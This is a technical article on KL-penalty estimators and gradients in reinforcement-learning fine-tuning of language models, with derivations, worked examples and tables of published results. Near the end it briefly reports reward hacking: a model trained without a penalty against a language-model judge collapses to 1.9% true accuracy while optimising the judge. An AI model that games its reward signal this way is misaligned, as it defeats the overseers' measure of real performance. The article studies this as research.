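The forward-KL version takes the top k tokens from the reference model, uses k5 for the remaining tokens, and adds Δ instead of subtracting it. Both versions are unbiased for any k. They reduce to sampling at k = 0 and are exact when k equals the vocabulary size. Drawing a separate token for step 3 is less noisy than reusing the token from the response, because the response token is usually in the top k and then provides no information about the remaining tokens.

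#### Results with top-k estimators

Zhang and Ba used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. The table below gives average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets. In every row except the first, they used a reference model that slowly followed the policy.

| KL term | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| k3 in the loss, fixed reference | 31.2% |
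| k3 in the loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL with extra entropy regularisation | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Top-k forward KL with extra entropy regularisation | 42.4% |

The extra regularisation is Δ, added as a penalty to discourage the policy from concentrating on its top tokens. Without it, forward KL scored much higher than reverse KL, and the policy's entropy was higher under forward KL for most of training. Adding Δ raised reverse KL's score to match forward KL's but made little difference to forward KL, which suggests that reverse KL's lower score came from a loss of variety in the policy's outputs.

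k3 in the loss and top-k forward KL have the same expected gradient when the samples are fresh, yet their scores differ by 7.5 points. Zhang and Ba credit the top-k method's lower noise and the additional information from many tokens at each prefix. Most of the benefit came from the exact terms. With k = 32, forward KL without the sampled remainder still reached 42.2%, although dropping the remainder makes the estimator biased. In a synthetic test, this truncated version had a smaller gradient error than the full estimator when there were few samples, while the full estimator was more accurate once there were enough samples to average out its noise.

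## The effect of a token on later KL costs

A token affects the KL penalty through its own log-ratio and through its effect on which prefixes come next, each of which has its own next-token KL. PPO-style programs that put log-ratios in the reward count both effects, because a token's return includes every later log-ratio, while programs that put a per-token k2 or k3 term in the loss count only the token's own term. This difference changes the policy that training reaches, even with fresh samples and no sampling noise.

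### The full gradient and the local gradient

Let d(s) be the probability that the policy reaches prefix s, and let KL_s be the next-token KL at that prefix. The chain rule gives the KL over responses as Σ_s d(s)·KL_s, so its gradient has two parts:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_s d(s)·∇KL_s + Σ_s KL_s·∇d(s)

The first part changes the next-token distributions while the prefixes stay as they are. The second changes how often the policy reaches each prefix.

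The same split appears in the sampled form. As with the return in PPO, log-ratios from before token t average out against that token's score, which leaves

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t (ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T) · ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

This is the full gradient. The local KL gradient keeps only the first log-ratio in each bracket:

E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t ρ_t · ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ] = Σ_s d(s)·∇KL_s

Tang and Munos derive both and call the local one a partial gradient of the sequence-level KL.

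In the running example, suppose the policy has reached π*, and let θ be the logit of a first A. The gradient for θ is the probability of A times the probability of B, or 5/36, times the difference between the two tokens' average weights. The reward differs by 0.9·ln 9 ≈ 1.978, because a first A leads to AA nine times in ten, so it pushes θ up with a gradient of 0.275. The token's own log-ratio differs by ln 5 ≈ 1.609, which pushes θ down by 0.224. The later KL is 0.368 after an A and zero after a B, which pushes θ down by another 0.051. Together the two KL terms cancel the reward, as they must at the optimum. The local gradient omits the 0.051, so θ keeps rising.

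### Squaring the sum or summing the squares

The previous section reported that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove this for a whole response treated as one action. Their k2 is therefore half the square of the response's total log-ratio:

½(ρ_1 + … + ρ_T)²

Its derivative is the total log-ratio times the total score, which on average is the full gradient. Most code works with tokens and adds up the squares instead:

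½ρ_1² + … + ½ρ_T²

The derivative of this sum is Σ_t ρ_t·∇log π(y_t | s_t), the local gradient. The two losses differ by the products ρ_s·ρ_t of log-ratios at different positions. These products account for the effect of one token on the KL at another.

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the gradient of the summed version is unbiased at a fixed prefix. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that such an update is generally biased for the sequence-level objective because it leaves out future log-ratios.

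### Where local training settles

Suppose each prefix has its own logits, and let R(s, a) be the expected reward after the policy writes token a at prefix s. With a local reverse-KL penalty, the update to the logits at s is d(s) times the gradient of

Σ_a π(a | s)·R(s, a) − β·KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

where R(s, a) counts as a constant. This is the original objective for a single choice, with R in place of the reward, so the update vanishes when

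π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( R(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

At the last token R is the reward itself, so one can solve for the final distributions first and work backwards.

The true optimum has the same form, except that the exponent is R(s, a)/β − K(s, a), where K(s, a) is the expected KL at all later tokens. Local training leaves out K. In the running example, this does not affect the second token, because no tokens follow it, so A still has probability 0.9 after a first A. The expected reward is 1.978 after a first A and 0 after a first B, so local training gives a first A odds of exp(1.978) ≈ 7.22 instead of 5. The probability of a first A is then 0.878 instead of 0.833, and the probability of AA is 0.791 instead of 0.750. K is 0.368 after a first A, and subtracting it recovers the correct odds, since 1.978 − 0.368 ≈ ln 5.

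The local updates are not the gradient of any objective. Let p be the probability of a first A and q the probability of a second A after it. The updates to their logits are

for p: p(1 − p)·[ q·ln 9 − ln( p/(1 − p) ) ]

for q: p·q(1 − q)·[ ln 9 − ln( q/(1 − q) ) ]

If both updates were derivatives of one function, the derivative of the first with respect to q's logit would equal the derivative of the second with respect to p's logit. The former derivative is p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)·ln 9. The latter has ln 9 − ln( q/(1 − q) ) in place of ln 9, so the two are equal only at q = 1/2. The updates therefore don't follow the gradient of any single function, although they do have a resting point.

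#### The same calculation for k3

For k3 in the loss, the penalty at each prefix is a forward KL, and the resting point has the form derived in the previous section, with R in place of the reward:

π(a | s) = β·π_ref(a | s) / ( λ_s − R(s, a) )

Here λ_s is the number that makes the probabilities at s add up to one. After a first A, λ_s ≈ 2.806, so the second token is A with probability 0.5/(2.806 − 2.197) ≈ 0.822, and the expected reward is 0.822·ln 9 ≈ 1.806. At the start, λ_s ≈ 2.435, so the first token is A with probability 0.795, and AA has probability 0.795 × 0.822 ≈ 0.653.

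| Penalty | First A | Second A after A | AA | KL(π‖π_ref) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, full gradient (π*) | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.549 | 1.099 |
| Reverse KL, local gradient (k2 per token) | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.646 | 1.091 |
| Forward KL over whole responses | 0.804 | 0.878 | 0.706 | 0.458 | 1.094 |
| k3 per token in the loss | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0.653 | 0.364 | 1.071 |

The two forward-KL rows differ for another reason. The forward KL over whole responses averages over prefixes sampled from the reference model. The policy cannot change how often these prefixes occur, so this divergence has no later KL costs to omit, and its true gradient is local. A program with k3 in the loss instead averages over prefixes sampled from the policy. The reference model samples A as the first token half the time and the policy does so about 80% of the time, so per-token k3 penalises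 the second token more heavily than the whole-response forward KL does. Tang and Munos conclude that per-token k3 does not give even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

### How much the omission can matter

In the running example, using local reverse KL lowers J by only 0.008. Since K is in the exponent alongside R/β, leaving it out is equivalent to adding β·K(s, a) to each token's reward. Only differences between tokens matter, because adding the same amount for every token at a prefix cancels out. With β = 0.001, a token that leads to 10 nats more KL than its alternative gets 0.01 more extra reward, which is small if a correct answer earns 1. With β = 0.05, the difference is 0.5.

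The damage can be severe when a token leads to a high reward that the reference model would rarely reach. Suppose the first token is either A or B, each with reference probability 1/2. Every response that starts with B earns 5. After A, there are 1,000 equally likely second tokens, one of which earns 10 while the rest earn 0. Let β = 1.

After an A, both methods give the lucky token a probability of 0.957, so the expected reward is 9.57. Raising the token's probability from 0.001 incurs a KL penalty of 6.43 nats, which reduces the value of an A to 3.14, less than the 5 for a B. π* therefore chooses A 13% of the time. The local resting point does not include this penalty in the choice between A and B, so it chooses A 99% of the time. Its J is 2.52, only slightly above the untrained reference model's 2.505, while the J of π* is 4.45.

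Response length is a more ordinary case. Ending a response means no further KL, while continuing it adds the KL of every later token. The full gradient counts all of that later KL against the decision to continue, while the local gradient counts only the decision's own log-ratio.

### Imitating a larger model

The later terms have their clearest measured effect in on-policy distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model on responses that the student writes. The teacher replaces π_ref and there is no reward, so R is zero everywhere and the local resting point is the teacher, as it is for the full gradient. If the student can match the teacher, the two gradients differ only in the path they take to it.

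*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes the difference between the full and local gradients as a change of teacher. The full gradient at a prefix equals the local reverse-KL gradient for an altered teacher, whose probabilities shift toward tokens after which the student already agrees with the original teacher. The paper calls this shift a future agreement bias.

In the running example, let the teacher be π* and the student the uniform model. The teacher's odds for a first A are 5. The KL from student to teacher on the second token is 0.511 after an A and zero after a B. This difference reduces the odds to 5·exp(−0.511) = 3, so the student's initial target probability for a first A is 0.75. As the student learns the second token, the KL after an A falls to zero and the target rises to the teacher's 5/6.

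Tang and Munos tested both gradients by distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with four samples per gradient. The full gradient lowered the KL faster than the local one, even in its simplest form, which multiplies the total log-ratio by the total score. Dropping the log-ratios from before each token reduced the noise and lowered the KL faster still, and so did subtracting the average total log-ratio of the other responses.

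Their experiment with a reward, at β = 0.001, tested the direction of the KL, so it cannot show whether the later terms matter for reward maximisation. Given the estimate above, they would probably have made little difference at that β anyway.

With several teachers, the two gradients are no longer zero at the same policy. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the policy that minimises a weighted average of the reverse KLs to all the teachers. Its probability for each token is proportional to the product of the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities and a value that sums over all continuations. Normalising the geometric mean alone gives a different policy.

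In a small example, two equally weighted teachers both give A and B probability 0.5 as the first token. After a B, both do the same for the second token, but after an A, one gives a second A probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The geometric mean is then √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each token, so the value after an A is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, compared with 1 after a B. The sequence-level optimum gives a first A probability 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 under local training, because it puts less probability on prefixes after which the teachers' distributions differ.

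### The price of the later terms

The later log-ratios also add noise, which can be large in long responses. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives worst-case bounds on the variance of the two gradients when the log-ratios and scores are bounded. The local gradient is a sum of T bounded terms, so its variance grows at most as T². In the full gradient, each of the T scores multiplies a sum of up to T log-ratios, so the bound grows as T⁴.

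The earlier example of 100 independent tokens, where A has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, shows that the full gradient estimate can be much noisier than the local one. Suppose one logit controls all 100 positions. No token affects any later KL, so the full and local gradients have the same average, 9.73. From a single response, the local estimate has a standard deviation of 0.30 and the full estimate 8.7. Subtracting the expected later KL as a baseline lowers the latter only to 6.9. The remaining noise comes from multiplying each token's score by later log-ratios that don't depend on that token.

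Much of this noise comes from using k1 for the later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives an alternative that weights token t by its own log-ratio plus the k3 estimates of all later tokens. The average gradient is still the reverse-KL gradient, since k3 is an unbiased estimate of each later KL. In the example, with the same baseline, the standard deviation falls from 6.9 to 0.35, close to the local gradient's. This works because the policy is near the reference, where k3 has little noise.

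Another option is to discount later log-ratios by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* tried this on two toy tasks, with γ ranging from 0 (the local gradient) to 1 (the full gradient). Higher values generally gave noisier gradients and less stable training. This is consistent with the results of Tang and Munos, whose full gradient improved when they reduced its noise. Which gradient gives faster learning depends on how much noise remains and how strongly early tokens affect later KL.

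### The dispute over long reasoning

Zhang and Ba argue that training for reasoning should use the local penalty. They write that the sequence-level KL does not help in this setting, where chains of reasoning are long and their rewards are reliable, though they grant that it looks more correct for the stated objective.

Their main evidence comes from the search-engine experiment described in the previous section. Average accuracy was:

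| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9% |
| WARP | 10.6% |
| PPO | 30.3% |
| GRPO, k3 in the loss | 31.2% |
| GRPO, k3 in the loss, moving reference | 34.8% |

WARP, a 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues, uses a sequence-level KL. According to Zhang and Ba, the gap between WARP and GRPO confirms that the local penalty is crucial.

WARP and GRPO differ in much more than the later log-ratios. WARP puts a reverse KL in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss and so follows the gradient of a forward KL. WARP's reference is a moving average of the policy, while plain GRPO's is fixed. The last row is therefore the closer match, and the gap there is larger. Unlike GRPO, WARP as published also trains several policies separately, merges their weights, and moves the result part of the way back toward the starting model.

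The 20-point gap seems too large for later KL or its noise to explain, unless WARP ran with a much larger β than the GRPO runs or drifted very far. The GRPO runs used β = 0.001, at which a response with a total log-ratio of 100 nats would lose only 0.1 of reward. A model that improves only from 5.9% to 10.6% has barely learned the task, and merging, a strong penalty or poorly chosen settings could each explain that. PPO reached 30.3%, and it usually penalizes tokens for later KL too. If this run did so, the later terms alone did not prevent learning.

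Zhang and Ba may still be right in practice. Their benchmark measures accuracy, whereas the full gradient is correct for J, which also includes the KL. When the reward is reliable and β is small, an approximate penalty with low variance may work better than a correct but noisy one.

### Adding the later terms to GRPO

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* takes the opposite position. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage Â, which depends on how the response's reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. The paper's method, FRPO, subtracts the remaining log-ratios from this advantage:

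Â_t = sg( Â − β·(ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T) )

It needs about ten extra lines of code and no extra passes through either model. The subtraction comes after GRPO normalises the rewards, for reasons the next section explains. In the same experiments, every run that put the KL in the reward before normalisation collapsed.

The experiments trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Each problem got five responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The main measure was pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. The table gives pass@16 and the average accuracy of a single attempt, both as unweighted averages over the paper's six mathematics benchmarks.

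| Model | Measure | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | pass@16 | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| 1.7B | single attempt | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| 4B | pass@16 | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 4B | single attempt | 42.5% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| 30B | pass@16 | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |
| 30B | single attempt | 49.9% | 45.7% | 53.6% |

With the largest model, FRPO had the highest pass@16 on all six benchmarks. Its biggest gain was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, where it scored 45.2% against 22.0% with the KL in the loss. With the 4-billion-parameter model, scores were higher with the KL in the loss than with FRPO on both AIME 2024 (46.5% to 41.1%) and AIME 2025 (50.9% to 42.2%). With the smallest model, the differences were small and their direction varied by benchmark. The paper suggests that this model may be near the limit of its reasoning ability under the training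 budget, but that would not explain FRPO's lower scores with the 4-billion-parameter model.

For the largest model, the paper's plots also show higher final entropy and less drift with FRPO, but it gives no numbers. It measures drift with a quantity called PPO-KL, which it describes as distance from the reference policy. In PPO code, PPO-KL usually means the distance from the recent policy snapshot that generated the samples. If it means that here too, the curve shows that FRPO took smaller steps but not how far the policy moved from π_ref.

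FRPO changes more than the later KL terms. It uses reverse KL, while the usual k3 loss follows forward KL. It also applies PPO's probability ratio and clipping to the KL term along with the advantage, whereas the separate KL loss has neither. The paper lists β = 0.01 for FRPO but no β for the comparison runs.

One of the paper's smaller experiments keeps the later terms and changes only how they are estimated. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average pass@16 was 52.4% with k3 and 52.2% with k1. The paper also tested k3 with a baseline subtracted, out of concern that k3, which is never negative, pushes every token in the same direction. The baseline was the average KL per token times the number of tokens remaining, and subtracting it lowered average pass@16 to 47.9%. The number of tokens remaining depends on what the policy writes later, so this is not a true baseline. Subtracting it also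 removes most of the penalty for longer responses, which the later terms are partly meant to provide.

### A cleaner comparison

The discounted weights from *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* would make a cleaner test possible. Every run would use the same reverse-KL weight for token t,

ρ_t + γ·ρ_{t+1} + γ²·ρ_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t}·ρ_T

and only γ would change. At γ = 0 this is the gradient of k2 per token in the loss, and at γ = 1 it is the full gradient. In the running example, γ = 1/2 would give a first A a probability of 0.857, between 0.878 and 0.833. The reference model, reward normalisation, clipping, number of updates per batch and random seeds would be the same in every run.

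Each γ would need several values of β to compare rewards at equal sequence-level KL, because the local gradient allows more divergence at the same β. In the running example, it ends at a KL of 0.646 instead of 0.549. The range should include values of β large enough for later KL to matter, since β = 0.001 would probably give a null result whichever side is right.

To control for noise separately, a second set of runs could replace the later log-ratios with exact next-token KLs, which have the same average and less noise at each position. If the full gradient did worse than the local penalty with sampled log-ratios but better with exact KLs, the local penalty's advantage in the first runs would be due to noise.

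## Stale samples, normalised rewards and moving references

The gradients in the last two sections assume that every response comes from the policy being trained, that the reward reaches the optimiser unscaled, and that the reference model never changes. Large training runs often break all three assumptions.

### Samples from another distribution

PPO-style programs generate a large batch of responses and split it into several updates, so the later updates use samples from an older policy. Asynchronous systems keep generating responses while the optimiser works, so their samples can lag many updates behind. The probabilities can differ even without a lag, because one program generates the responses and another trains on them. DeepSeek (2025) notes in its V3.2 report that the two programs may compute different probabilities from the same parameters.

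Let π_old be the distribution that actually produced the tokens. For a single choice, the average of k1 is then

E_{y∼π_old}[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] = KL(π_old‖π_ref) − KL(π_old‖π)

This is negative whenever π_old is closer to the reference model than to the current policy, as measured by these two divergences. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, π_old gives A 0.6, and the current policy gives A 0.7. The true KL is 0.082, but k1 averages 0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002. k3 can't be negative, but it averages 0.093, which is also wrong.

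Stale samples also change the gradient of k1 in the loss. Its average is zero with fresh samples but −∇KL(π_old‖π) with stale ones, so minimising the loss pushes the policy away from the sampler. In the example, the gradient for A's logit is −0.1, so the optimiser raises A's probability further above 0.7.

Sampling settings can have a similar effect. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax. For the policy that gives A a probability of 0.9, the true KL is 0.368. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler draws A 98.8% of the time and k1 averages 0.561. At a temperature of 2, it draws A 75% of the time and k1 averages 0.038.

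Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a cutoff of 0.9, the sampler in this example always draws A. Every k1 estimate is then 0.588 and every k3 estimate is 0.143. Reweighting cannot correct these estimates, because B is never drawn and its contribution is missing.

### Importance weights for tokens and sequences

When the sampler can produce every token, importance sampling corrects the average. It multiplies each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the sampler:

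E_{y∼π}[ f(y) ] = E_{y∼π_old}[ w(y)·f(y) ], where w(y) = π(y)/π_old(y)

In the example with 0.6 and 0.7, the weights are 7/6 for A and 3/4 for B, and the weighted average of k1 equals the true KL of 0.082.

For a sequence, the ratio w_t of a single token corrects the choice of that token at a given prefix. It does not correct how often the prefix occurs, which still depends on the old policy. If the uniform reference model generates the samples in the running example and the current policy is π*, the token-corrected KL is 0.427, the value found earlier for reference-model prefixes, and not the true 0.549. To correct the prefixes as well, the program must multiply the ratios of all tokens so far:

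W_t = w_1 · w_2 · … · w_t

If the first token is A, w_1 is (5/6)/(1/2) = 5/3, and weighting the second token's KL by w_1 restores the total of 0.549. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO, like PPO, uses the single-token ratio, although the product of ratios would give an unbiased correction. If a term also depends on later tokens, as a final reward or a later log-ratio does, its correction must include the ratios of those tokens too.

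Programs avoid the product of the token ratios because its variance grows exponentially with length. Suppose the sampler gives token A probability 0.6 at every position and the current policy gives it 0.62. A single ratio has a standard deviation of 0.04. But over 1,000 independent tokens the product has a variance of 4.3, and by the usual rule of thumb 1,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 190 fresh ones. Over 10,000 tokens the variance is about 17 million, and a handful of responses dominate every average. Shah and colleagues identify this variance as the obstacle to an unbiased sequence-level estimate. They write that, in practice, programs apply the token ratio to KL in the reward and no ratio to KL in the loss.

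### Corrected losses

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the missing ratio in GRPO's KL term. Their method, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), starts from a KL-regularised objective and derives the multiplier that each stale sample needs. In RPG, the sampling policy is also the reference, so the log-ratio is log w. The multipliers of ∇log π are

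for reverse KL: w·( r − β·log w )

for forward KL: w·r − β·( w − 1 )

With a separate reference model, the reverse-KL multiplier becomes w·( r − β·log(π/π_ref) ). The forward-KL penalty needs no outer weight because forward KL is an average over the reference distribution, and the samples here come from that distribution.

The corrected estimator in DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies k3 by the token ratio and leaves the whole product in the loss:

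w_t · ( u_t − 1 − log u_t )

The ratio contains the current policy, so the training library differentiates it too. As with k3++, which is the case π_old = π, the terms in u_t − 1 cancel and leave the gradient

−w_t·log u_t·∇log π

This is the reverse-KL gradient with a weight for stale samples. The change therefore corrects the direction of the KL as well as the staleness. It matters even on fresh samples, where w_t equals 1 but its gradient is not zero. Putting a stop-gradient around w_t would bring back the forward-KL gradient.

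DeepSeek is mainly concerned with tokens that the current policy has made very unlikely. With plain k3 in the loss, a token 100 times less probable under the policy than under the reference model has a multiplier of −99, as calculated earlier. If the token is also ten times less probable under the policy than under the sampler, the corrected multiplier is 0.1 × (−4.6) = −0.46. DeepSeek says that the large multipliers cause noisy updates that accumulate and degrade later samples, and that the correction helps training converge stably. The corrected gradient is still local, and its prefixes still come from the old policy.

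DeepSeek made three other changes to limit the mismatch:

- The program drops a response from the reward term if its advantage is negative and the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. Here π_old is the probability that the inference program reported, so the test covers both causes of mismatch.
- V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Training reuses the selection that the inference program made.
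- When top-p or a similar rule has removed tokens during sampling, training removes the same tokens from the current policy. The ratios are then valid, but they describe the truncated policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested RPG by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition problems after 400 training steps. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The RPG rows use the stop-gradient form of the loss.

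| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.1% | 48.3% |
| RPG, reverse KL | 57.1% | 50.7% |

The comparison with GRPO is weak evidence about the effect of the missing ratio, because the RPG runs also used DAPO's wider clipping range and its filtering of prompts that are too easy or too hard. DAPO is a closer match, but it has no KL term to correct. A run with RPG's settings and an unweighted KL term would isolate the effect of the correction. RPG also clips its weights, which adds some bias but lowers variance.

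### Asynchronous training at lags of 5, 10 and 20

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement (in the reward or in the loss) under asynchronous sampling. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They set the lag to 5, 10 or 20, drew 16 responses of up to 4,096 tokens per prompt, and trained for up to 350 steps with β = 0.005.

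k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable. Runs with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no KL penalty were unstable. The pattern was the same when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problems at a lag of 10, and there k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation task.

Without a penalty, nothing pulls the policy back toward the region its stale samples cover, which would explain why a modest β helped here even though the same group's on-policy code experiment went best without a penalty. Shah and colleagues also report that the instabilities of k1 in the loss were worse off-policy. This fits the calculation above, in which k1 only adds noise on fresh samples but drives the policy away from the sampler on stale ones.

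All four methods have biased gradients at these lags. The experiments therefore show which errors training can tolerate, but not whether the stable runs approached π*.

### Group normalisation and the arcsine objective

GRPO samples G responses to each prompt and computes the advantage of response i from the rewards of the group:

Â_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / sd(r)

The division by the standard deviation changes the objective. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and let p be the pass rate, the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. In a very large group the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Subtracting the mean has no effect on the expected gradient, which is therefore

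∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇( 2·arcsin √p )

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves this identity and credits an earlier paper for the observation. The reward gradient is twice as large as the gradient of the pass rate at p = 0.5 and about 10 times as large at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

A KL term in the loss does not pass through this normalisation, so its size stays the same. For each prompt, the update points in the direction of

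∇p − β·√(p(1−p))·∇KL

The effective β is thus half the nominal value at p = 0.5 and a tenth of it at p = 0.01. It differs between prompts and changes as the policy improves, so a single nominal β trains the policy toward a different posterior for each prompt.

In an example with β = 1 and the full KL gradient, AA has a reward of 1 and the other three responses have a reward of 0. Without normalisation, the posterior probability of AA is 0.475. With normalisation, training from the reference model converges to a probability p of 0.810 for AA, which is the posterior for β ≈ 0.39. If β = 1/2 with normalisation, p keeps rising towards 1, because near p = 1 the scale factor grows faster than the pull of the penalty.

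The small groups used in practice limit this effect. For a group of G responses, the average scale factor is E[sd(r)]/(p(1−p)), which never exceeds √(G − 1). With 16 responses, it is about 1.9 at p = 0.5 and 3.7 at p = 0.01. The large-group value at p = 0.01 is 10, but with 16 responses 85% of groups contain no right answer and contribute nothing. The effective β therefore differs between these prompts by a factor of about two, compared with five for large groups. With only two responses per prompt, the scale factor is always 1 and GRPO optimises the pass rate itself.

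Some training methods, including those used for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, avoid the problem by subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Shah and colleagues used Dr. GRPO in their asynchronous runs.

### KL in the reward before normalisation

A programmer might try to treat reward and penalty alike by subtracting the KL first and normalising the result. Each response then has the adjusted reward r − β·(ρ_1 + … + ρ_T), and in a large group the expected gradient is

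∇( p − β·KL ) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the adjusted rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* objects that this no longer optimises the arcsine objective minus a KL penalty. The penalty now has the same prompt-dependent scale as the reward, and s itself depends on β and on how the log-ratios vary. All tokens in a response also share one advantage, which discards the information about where the KL arose.

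The method looks better when judged against the original objective J, because the expected update for each prompt points along ∇J. The size of the update is a more serious problem. Suppose five responses to a prompt are all wrong and their total log-ratios are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats. With β = 0.001, the adjusted rewards run from −0.001 to −0.005. After normalisation the advantages are 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, and they would be the same for any positive β. Normalisation therefore gives reward differences of a few thousandths as much weight as the difference between right and wrong. The same happens close to π*, where all adjusted rewards are nearly equal and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the remaining noise.

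In that paper, Yao and colleagues report that every run with this method collapsed, which they attribute to the distorted objective. Magnified noise is another plausible cause. Results from Shah and colleagues suggest that the division by a standard deviation is responsible, since their runs with k1 in the reward were stable and they subtracted a baseline without dividing. Yao and colleagues' own method, FRPO, avoids both problems by subtracting the KL after normalisation.

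### Averaging over tokens

The KL over a response is a sum over its tokens, but many programs average instead. The effect on β depends on whether they also average the reward term.

GRPO's usual loss divides both the reward term and the penalty term by the response length T. When all responses have the same length, this shrinks the step size but doesn't change the balance between the two terms. When lengths differ, each token of a short response receives a larger update than each token of a long one with the same advantage, so a long wrong answer loses less probability per token than a short one. Shah and colleagues instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which is the same for every response.

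If a program subtracts β times the average log-ratio per token from a reward that isn't divided by length, the effective β becomes β/T, where T is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, and every token has a log-ratio of 0.02 nats. The log-ratios sum to 2 and 20 nats. At β = 0.05, the summed penalties are 0.1 and 1, while the averaged penalty is 0.001 for both. The effective β is therefore 0.0005 for the short response and 0.00005 for the long one.

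With this averaged penalty, setting the full gradient to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( T(y)·( r(y) − λ )/β )

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For right-or-wrong rewards λ lies between 0 and 1, so the exponent is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and both grow with length. The optimum favours long right answers over short ones relative to the reference model, although the reward treats them equally.

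### References that follow the policy

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how long runs with a fixed reference model can stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does the same and also resets the optimiser's state each time.

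If the policy reaches its optimum before every reset, the effect is easy to calculate. Each phase multiplies the previous distribution by exp(r/β), so after i phases

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( i·r(y)/β )

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the posterior for a penalty of β/i. In the running example with β = 1, the probability of AA is 0.750 after the first phase, 0.964 after the second and 0.996 after the third. The policy heads for collapse, and the number of resets determines how far it gets.

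Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this equivalence and then show that it does not predict training results. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model to represent true preferences and a smaller learned one as the training reward. Resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched this. Resets also raised the win rates of two of the other three models by 8 and 16 points, but made little difference to the third. On a second dataset, of general instructions, resets and a fixed reference gave similar results for two models, and the fixed reference did better for the largest.

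Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to training dynamics, since the optimum is the same. Late in each phase, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small parameter changes matter less and the learned reward is more accurate. Two finite runs with the same theoretical optimum can therefore end at different policies.

A reference can also follow the policy continuously, as a moving average of the policy's parameters. Zhang and Ba used such a reference in the search experiments described earlier. This kind of reference doesn't define a fixed posterior either. Once the policy stops moving, the average catches up with it and the penalty vanishes, so both can stop changing only where the reward gradient is also zero. The penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. The same applies to RPG, which resets its reference every few steps or when the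 measured KL exceeds a limit.

### Training without a KL penalty

Setting β to zero removes the posterior. Every policy that always earns the highest reward is then optimal, whether it writes one right answer or many. The starting model, the optimiser and the length of training determine which one the run approaches. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO drops the penalty to let the model explore further and to save the memory a reference model would use.

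Whether this works depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a small language model judged them. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
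| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

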